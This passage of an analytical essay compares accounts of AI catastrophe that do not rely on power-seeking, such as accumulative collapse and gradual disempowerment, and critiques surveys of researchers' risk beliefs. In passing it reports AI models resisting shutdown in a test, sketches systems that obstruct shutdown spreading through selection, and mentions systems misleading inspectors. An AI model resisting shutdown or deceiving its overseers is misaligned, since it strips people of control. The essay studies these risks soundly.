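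Li and colleagues don't claim that accumulated harms will cause a collapse, and they say that repeated use of AI can also be good for people. They rightly point out that a harm may exist even if it is hard to detect, but the difficulty of detecting it isn't evidence that it exists. If Kasirzadeh's supporters assumed hidden damage in every quiet year, nothing could count against the hypothesis.

They could avoid this by making predictions in advance. Systems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small shocks, so researchers could measure how long power grids, markets and public services take to recover from minor failures, and compare places that rely heavily on AI with places that don't. If recovery stayed just as quick while AI spread, the hypothesis would look less likely. If recovery slowed where people relied most on AI, this would support the claim about lost resilience,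 though not the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

Kasirzadeh says there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She gives no probability for either, and her argument shows only that the accumulative path deserves investigation.

### What Vredenburgh takes from the distinction

Other researchers have adopted the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the systemic risks of AI into decisive and accumulative ones, and counts mass unemployment as accumulative. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses the distinction to argue that a decline in shared prosperity could polarise societies and eventually contribute to a catastrophe.

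Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies it to an argument about how humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways this could happen. Technical limits could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban it, powerful AI could turn out to be aligned, or safety measures could work perfectly.

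Vredenburgh replies in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that technical limits might not be enough. Even if AI stopped improving, people could keep building today's systems into banks, governments and armies until one failure spread through them all.

She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without one powerful bank causing it. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no problem was serious enough to prompt stricter rules until reserves were too low everywhere. The comparison supports the idea that a system can lose resilience without anyone noticing, but economies eventually recover from financial crises, so it doesn't help explain a permanent collapse.

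Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban powerful AI. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risk, but warns that in a society slowly losing resilience, the first serious accident may be the collapse itself. She points instead to the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock. The operator of the ten power stations could likewise calculate what would happen if one failed. Researchers still need to develop comparable tests for a society's dependence on AI.

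She also doubts that the precautionary principle would lead politicians to a ban. Roughly, the principle is that they should avoid choices with a large enough chance of very serious harm. But the result depends on whether they consider their choices separately or together. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new use of AI independently adds a chance of one in 10,000. Each use would be allowed, but 1,000 of them together create a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh sees nothing in the principle that settles which approach politicians should take, and the slow response to climate change makes her pessimistic about which one they will choose.

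Like Kasirzadeh, Vredenburgh neither relies on a convergent drive for this argument nor denies that one exists. But she defines decisive risk more narrowly, as risk from agents who intentionally use means of destruction they control, and gives nuclear war as an example. Kasirzadeh compares the steady build-up of nuclear weapons to accumulative risk. The danger from nuclear weapons can therefore count as either kind, depending on whether one considers the war or the build-up before it.

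### Monitoring many sectors and overseeing advanced AI

Kasirzadeh proposes two levels of governance. She wants central oversight for decisive risk, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. Monitoring for accumulative risk would be distributed, with a different body watching each sector and all of them sharing what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

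If most hospitals, banks and power companies in a country depended on the same AI model, one fault could affect all three at once. Each regulator might consider this dependence acceptable in its own sector, and they would see the shared risk only by combining their data. Kasirzadeh thinks such blind spots are common because specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophic risks use different methods and rarely connect their findings.

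The regulators would also need something to measure. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) describes an existing framework that uses indicators to assess how vulnerable a society is to advanced AI and how well it can cope and adapt. The paper also looks for a way to assess companies that deploy AI agents, since a company can measure its own risks carefully and still leave other people more exposed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make societies resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

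The two levels could conflict, although Kasirzadeh considers them complementary. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their case for resilience that if central oversight limited advanced AI to a few developers, more sectors might come to depend on the same few models. Such a policy could make a chain of failures more likely even as it reduced the risk of a takeover. Governments could limit the danger of a chain of failures by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to show regularly that they can still operate with their AI switched off.

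## How many researchers hold this combination of views

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about extinction, timelines and everyday harms, so they give only loose limits on how many researchers think alignment is hard but doubt that AI will tend to seek power. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and one AI researcher wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from "rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This view is close to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but it is one anonymous comment.

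### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers on a fellowship in Cambridge. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

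To find out what divides experts, Field used a language model to extract common objections and counterarguments from 42 earlier interviews about AI risk. He turned them into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the seven most relevant. AGI here means AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

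| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about** | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| **Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives** | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| **Catastrophic risks are generally overstated** | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| **We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly** | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
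| **Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs** | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| **Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time** | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| **Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks** | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect drives for self-preservation and control, and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. But Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. That threshold is low enough that many people could hold views that fit neither cluster, such as that AI will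 remain a tool and still cause a catastrophe.

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI to have drives for self-preservation and control. The two groups disagreed much more about whether people could always turn AI off. The main dispute in this sample therefore seems to have been about whether people would stay in control, whatever drives AI had. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, so their averages could easily have been different.

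### What Field's figures imply about the combination

Field's published totals don't show how many people held any particular pair of views, but they do set limits. Between 26% and 49% of respondents didn't agree about the drives but wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. The figure is 26% if everyone who expected the drives was among the 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned, and 49% if everyone who didn't agree about the drives was among them too. It is probably in the lower part of that range, because the two beliefs tended to go together.

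This is only a rough guide to the number who hold the combination. A researcher can worry about catastrophe because of terrorists without thinking alignment is hard. The 49% also includes people who chose the neutral answer. And someone who believes in instrumental convergence might reject the statement that drives will emerge "spontaneously" because she thinks agents would seek power as a means to their goals.

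Many respondents may not have known the argument they were in effect judging. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the concept were less likely to think that AI would remain a tool (29%, compared with 41% of the rest).

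Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read the research. He also gave respondents one of four short texts, including an essay by Stuart Russell on misaligned goals and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None clearly changed opinions. A short text is a weak test of what a thorough education would do, but the result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause.

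### Why "only 3%" does not measure disbelief

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a much larger survey from University College London, seems to show that hardly any researchers fear an AI catastrophe. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and 4,260 responded. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, sometimes putting one answer in two or three.

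| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | 10.6% |
| **Misuse** | 9.9% |
| **Misinformation** | 8.8% |
| **Jobs** | 7.1% |
| **Alignment and control** | 4.0% |
| **Power concentrated in a few companies or people** | 3.9% |
| **Existential risk** | 3.4% |
| **Human disempowerment** | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Some answers fit this conclusion. One respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried about how people would use much stupider AI for their own benefit.

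But the question asked people to pick only their greatest worry, so it didn't measure which other dangers they believe in. Only 8.8% picked misinformation, yet in another survey of AI researchers, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread. Similarly, the fact that only 3.4% picked existential risk doesn't mean that nearly everyone else dismissed it.

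The answers also overlap. Someone who fears Christiano's gradual loss of control might have written about alignment, disempowerment, concentrated power or a lack of human oversight, which are all separate categories. The survey shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it can't show how many of the other 97% think AI will seek power, or how many think alignment is easy.

### What AI Impacts asked about alignment

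The 83% figure comes from the latest of four surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run since 2016. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited authors from six leading conferences and journals and analysed 1,580 responses. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A quarter of respondents put it at 25% or more.

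These figures combine very different routes to catastrophe. A sudden takeover by a power-seeking system would count, but so would gradual disempowerment, or a war in which people used AI to build the weapons. One version of the question was limited to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", but that still covers both systems that resist control and systems that people come to depend on.

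AI Impacts also asked about alignment directly in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Respondents read an argument by Stuart Russell, who first says that the goals people give an AI system may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and then makes the case for instrumental convergence. Respondents then judged whether the argument pointed to an important problem and how hard that problem was compared with others in AI.

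*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of survey respondents thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI. *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a commentary on the results, notes that 41% called it a "very important problem" and describes it as odd that so few ranked it among the most important in the field.

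The survey question can't be used to count researchers who hold this combination of views, because respondents had to rate Russell's argument as a whole. A researcher who accepts his first point, which is roughly that alignment is hard, but doubts his second might call the problem very important because of the first or unimportant because of the second.

The 2024 edition has a similar problem. According to Portfolio, 46% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Some of them may have imagined a system that seized power, while others may have imagined a badly designed one that a government had put in charge.

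### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues say the framing of the AI Impacts surveys undermines their value. They object that the surveys treat researchers as forecasters with special knowledge of the future and ask them for a probability of extinction, which leaves little room for uncertainty or for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

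AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to criticisms of this kind. The invitations didn't mention risk, and half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms before any question mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit in protest. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance (5%) of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else.

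This is a good answer to the objection that the sample overrepresented worried people. But if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median answer as everyone else, we can't learn much from the median about what respondents think of a particular argument, such as instrumental convergence. AI Impacts doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and says it isn't clear what sort of terrible outcome respondents have in mind.

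Wording can also change the answers greatly. In an experiment cited in the FAQ, other researchers showed people examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this effect would hold up widely, and notes that many of its own respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. Wording had a less extreme effect on its questions about timelines. In the 2024 edition, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098.

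AI Impacts criticises the London survey in turn for a response rate of only 4%, although O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The figures differ because about 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, and about 4% gave answers that the researchers used.

### Smaller polls and interviews

Other surveys find that many experts expect severe harm but disagree about its source. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on an MIT panel of 272 specialists in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy. When they named their top three concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 24% included centralised power, the next most common.

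In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 38% thought the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use, and 28% chose economic and political effects such as concentrated power. Misaligned AI ranked below both. The poll is small, but it is the only one of these surveys taken after the Hugging Face attack, so the others can't show whether the attack persuaded anyone that AI seeks power.

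Interviews can show how a person's views fit together, but totals can't. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* describes a series of interviews by Palisade Research, the group behind the maths shutdown test, with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more.

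Nanda also helped to show that unclear instructions explained the models' resistance in the shutdown test, so anyone who knew only about that work might have counted him among those who aren't worried. A researcher can reject one piece of evidence for power-seeking and still think that the risk of extinction is high, or that AI may seek power. Palisade says that its interviewees aren't representative. It found them through personal contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

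### A question that would measure the group

None of these surveys asked the same people separately whether alignment is hard and whether AI will tend to seek power, so the size of the group that accepts the first claim and doubts the second is unknown. A survey could measure it with three short questions:

Suppose that developers use methods like today's to build AI agents that do almost all intellectual work better than people.

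1. Even if the developers try hard to prevent it, how likely is it that many of these agents will often fail to do what the people they serve want, because the agents have the wrong objectives?
2. Would most of these agents, whatever their goals, try to gain or keep control over people or resources beyond what their tasks require? *Probably / Probably not / The arguments and evidence so far don't settle it / I haven't thought about it enough to say*
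3. If no AI agent ever tried to do this, how likely is it that AI would still cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control?

People who gave a high probability in the first question and chose "probably not" in the second would accept that alignment is hard but deny that AI will seek power. Those who chose the third answer to the second question would only doubt that it will. The third question would show how many people think the danger remains even if AI doesn't seek power.

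The questions avoid the term "instrumental convergence" because most of Field's respondents didn't know it. Organisers should ask these questions before showing people any argument for or against the drive to seek power, and vary the question order to check whether it affects the answers. They would also have to publish how many people gave each combination of answers, because separate totals would leave as wide a range for the number holding both views as Field's did. They would need to recruit more people at the leading AI companies, whom the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents because those companies now publish less of their research.

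## What the failure stories share and where they differ

The seven accounts differ in what causes the harm, how far it spreads and whether people could undo it. Two researchers could agree that AI would endanger humanity even if no system sought power, and still want different remedies, because one expects accidents and the other expects companies to displace people.

| Account | Authors' view of the drive | What causes the harm | How it spreads | How it ends | Why people might not recover |
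|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Erratic failure** | Sohl-Dickstein doubts it | Unpredictable mistakes by capable systems | It mostly stays where it starts | Something like an industrial accident | Only if the system controlled something like a nuclear arsenal |
| **Hospital algorithm** | Obermeyer's team does without it | A badly chosen target | Many hospitals use similar tools | Unfair treatment | The people harmed lack power, but correction is possible |
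| **Measurable goals** | Christiano expects it, but Part I mostly does without it | Very effective pursuit of proxies | Institutions use AI to run things and to check the results | People no longer steer society | They depend on the systems and can't see what is wrong |
| **Normal technology** | Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it | People using AI for their own ends, and accidents | Slowly, as organisations adopt AI | Serious social harm, with people still in control | The authors expect people to cope |
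| **Automated companies** | Critch thinks AI may seek power, but the story does without it | Competition to produce more | Faster companies outgrow the rest | Companies use up what people need to live | People can't shut down companies they depend on |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Kulveit and colleagues do without it | Institutions stop needing people | The economy, culture and the state weaken one another | People have no influence | They have nothing left to bargain with |
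| **Accumulative collapse** | Kasirzadeh does without it | Many small harms | Along links between sectors, until a shock | Society breaks down | War or lost skills might prevent rebuilding |

None of these authors claims to have shown that AI won't seek power, so listing their accounts as evidence against a convergent drive would be a mistake.

Some failure stories that don't involve a drive for power still require capable agents. The hospital algorithm only predicted a number, but Christiano's and Critch's stories require systems that can plan and run whole organisations. Someone who thinks such systems are decades away can doubt that either story will happen soon, whatever she thinks about power-seeking.

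### What takes the place of the drive

In the standard argument, the convergent drive to seek power explains why many different AI systems would threaten human control and why they would persist when people tried to stop them. An account without this drive needs another explanation for both.

Accidents are random mistakes, which have no common direction and don't persist against opposition. This is why erratic failure is so hard to turn into a permanent catastrophe. Accidents also don't reintroduce power-seeking at the level of companies or states.

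Whether a proxy gives a system reason to seek power depends on the proxy. Predicting a patient's costs gives a system no reason to acquire anything. Pursuing profit does, because almost any company can earn more if it has fewer rivals and friendlier regulators. Instrumental convergence therefore applies to a company that cares only about profit. Such a company has some of the same reasons to seek power as Bostrom's paperclip maker, and many real companies act on those reasons by buying competitors and lobbying.

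Thorstad's question applies here too, because lobbying is a long way from disempowering humanity. Real companies stop short of that partly because courts and voters can punish them, and partly because their employees have consciences and don't want to go to prison. Automation would remove the second restraint by replacing the employees. Someone could therefore doubt that AI systems will seek power and still worry that automated companies will.

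Competition can select for power-seeking among companies and states, making it common even if it starts out rare. A state that automated its army early might gain an advantage over more cautious neighbours without planning any conquest, and its success would encourage others to copy it.

Human ambition openly brings back power-seeking, this time by people. It is the best supported of the four substitutes, since many people in history have seized power, but a story that relies on it must also explain why AI would help them keep it. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) is an interim summary of research that Kulveit and Douglas helped to supervise. It suggests that AI systems could replace soldiers and workers who might rebel, and that systems that strictly followed the law could enforce laws written to keep a government in office. Tarsney found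 that instrumental convergence predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, and a ruler with such AI systems would have a better chance than one who needs human soldiers.

### When no AI system is an adversary

An AI system that wanted to keep power would have reason to hide its intentions. Without such systems, warning signs could stay visible for longer, and developers could trust their tests more. But a system trained to make things look good may still mislead its inspectors without having any larger plan.

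But people also have to recognise the signs as warnings, and if they lost power to AI gradually, the early stages would look like good news to those best placed to stop the process. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the first companies and politicians to rely on AI would succeed, which would encourage their rivals to do the same. Later, a board that overruled its AI might see the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy.

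Successful repairs can also be misleading. They are dangerous when they work well enough to build confidence and then stop working on more capable systems. Christiano's story depends on something like this. If nobody could correct faulty systems, repeated failures would probably put people off using them, and there would be no disaster if every fault were easy to correct.

Some people hope that a serious accident would prompt a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh raises a moral problem with relying on this. Suppose a regulator enforces safety rules loosely because she expects an accident to win support for a ban. She would be using the victims as a means of protecting everyone else, which many moral views forbid. Without such a plan, survival depends largely on luck, because the accident has to be bad enough to change people's minds but not so bad that they can't recover.

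Another apparent advantage is that people could simply switch off a system that didn't resist. GideonF assumes that developers know how to build AI that always shuts down when asked, and describes eight ways people could still lose their influence for good. Several of them don't require any AI to misbehave:

- Food, power and medical care might depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be a catastrophe in itself.
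- Companies that used the off switch might lose out to companies that never did.
- Each owner might want the others to switch off first, so that she could overtake them before switching off her own systems.
- Owners might give up the switch because they thought AI had moral rights or deserved to succeed humanity, or legislators might give AI a legal right to keep running.

One of the other routes to failure also leads to power-seeking AI, because a method that makes today's systems accept shutdown might fail on later ones. Selection could also make systems less likely to accept shutdown. Suppose that 1% of systems happen to obstruct it, and that each year owners switch off a fifth of the others and replace them with copies of the systems still running. The obstructive systems would make up about 47% of the total after 20 years and 89% after 30. But owners who tested for obstruction could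 remove most of these systems at the start, so this would happen only if nobody checked.

GideonF only sketches these routes and gives no probabilities. Still, the routes show that an off switch helps much less when many systems contribute to the harm. If 100 companies each did a little damage, a court might find none of them responsible, and closing one would leave the other 99 operating.

David Manheim objects in a comment on GideonF's post that people don't have this kind of control even now. He points out that a majority of citizens can't reliably get a company to turn off a data centre, and he thinks AI has so far had little to do with the concentration of power. He is right that any claim about losing control should start from the control people actually have. But a majority can still elect a government and change the law over several years, and gradual disempowerment would take away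 this slower kind of control.

### If every AI system did what its owner asked

We can separate failures of AI from failures of the people and institutions that use it by asking whether the harm would remain if every system did exactly what its owner asked. The answer depends on what "asked" means. Suppose a mayor tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. A system that follows her wording may discourage people from reporting crimes. If she cares about more than being re-elected, a system that does what she would want after seeing the results will try to make the streets safer.

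| Account | If AI follows the owner's wording | If AI does what a fully informed owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| **Erratic failure** | The harm disappears | The harm disappears |
| **Hospital algorithm** | It remains, because the makers asked for a prediction of cost | It mostly disappears if the hospital wants to treat the sickest patients |
| **Measurable goals** | It remains, because the owner asked for the proxy | Owners are safe from nasty surprises, but customers and citizens may not be |
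| **Normal technology** | Some accidents disappear, but surveillance and concentrated power remain | Much the same |
| **Automated companies** | It remains | Critch and Christiano disagree |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | It remains | Most people still lose influence, but some owners may keep theirs |
| **Accumulative collapse** | It mostly remains | It mostly remains, because fraudsters and careless companies get what they want |

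Of the seven accounts, only erratic failure disappears in both columns. The standard argument for catastrophe would too, because owners didn't ask for an AI takeover, unless one of them ordered it. In the other six accounts, some harm remains even if AI does what informed owners want, but it falls mainly on people who don't own the systems.

The remaining harm in the hospital case is not existential, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to be in the case they describe. In the story about measurable goals, fully obedient AI would also remove the main reason to fear a permanent loss of control, because people could ask their AI systems what was going wrong and get an honest answer. Automated companies, gradual disempowerment and accumulative collapse remain possible routes to existential catastrophe even if AI is fully obedient.

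For the first two stories, much depends on whether people can leave decisions to AI without losing ownership of their property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they can. An investor could compete by letting her AI make as much money as possible without ever checking in with her, and she would still own the money. If so, competition gives people a reason to let AI make their decisions, but not to give it their property.

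This reply is strong if AI is obedient, because the investor's system will hand over the money when she asks. It is much weaker if alignment is hard, because she would have to trust a system she had stopped supervising, and she might not find out that it was disobedient until she tried to spend the money. Even if the reply is right, most people would be left without influence. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of its potential humanity would lose under the remaining owners' rule.

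The case that accumulated harms would cause a permanent collapse is weak, so gradual disempowerment comes closest to explaining how people could permanently lose control even if AI obeyed its owners.

### Comparing the remedies

Technical work on alignment is the most direct remedy for erratic failures, and it would also make an AI takeover less likely. It could prevent much of the harm from proxies if it produced systems that understood and cared about what their owners meant. But it does little to prevent harm that owners choose or accept, and it could make some of that harm worse, for example by giving a dictator perfectly obedient machines to replace an army that might turn on him.

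Product regulation works best when a regulator can trace the harm to a particular product. Before approving a hospital algorithm, for example, a regulator could check whether its scores match patients' health. Regulators would need something more like the stress tests Vredenburgh recommends to guard against accumulative collapse, because every product might pass its own check while the country as a whole became more fragile.

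A competition policy that produced the many competing developers Narayanan and Kapoor want would spread power more widely, but it would also make it harder for developers to agree on restraint. Among three companies, only three pairs have to trust each other, while among 20 companies, 190 pairs do. A government could impose the same restraint on every company at home, but it would need a treaty to cover companies abroad.

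Protecting democratic control most directly addresses the harm AI could still do while obeying its owners. 80,000 Hours lists several proposals from Kulveit and colleagues, including measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. The delegates would have to be well aligned, so that last proposal depends on technical work succeeding.

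*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes AI that represents each citizen politically as promising, but objects to keeping people in charge once there is strong evidence that AI is aligned. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to something better could be a grave mistake. Someone who thinks alignment is hard can accept this and reply that we may not have such evidence for a long time.

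GideonF points to a problem for both competition policy and democratic control. A government may try to restrain companies, but it also competes with other governments for wealth and military strength, so it has its own reasons to automate quickly.

The remedies also differ in how long they can wait. Regulators can fix a biased algorithm after it has done harm, though the people it harmed suffer from the delay. Democratic protections are harder to add later, because citizens have to win them while institutions still need their cooperation. For example, a legal limit on automated policing would be easier to get from a government that still depended on human police officers than from one that had already replaced them.
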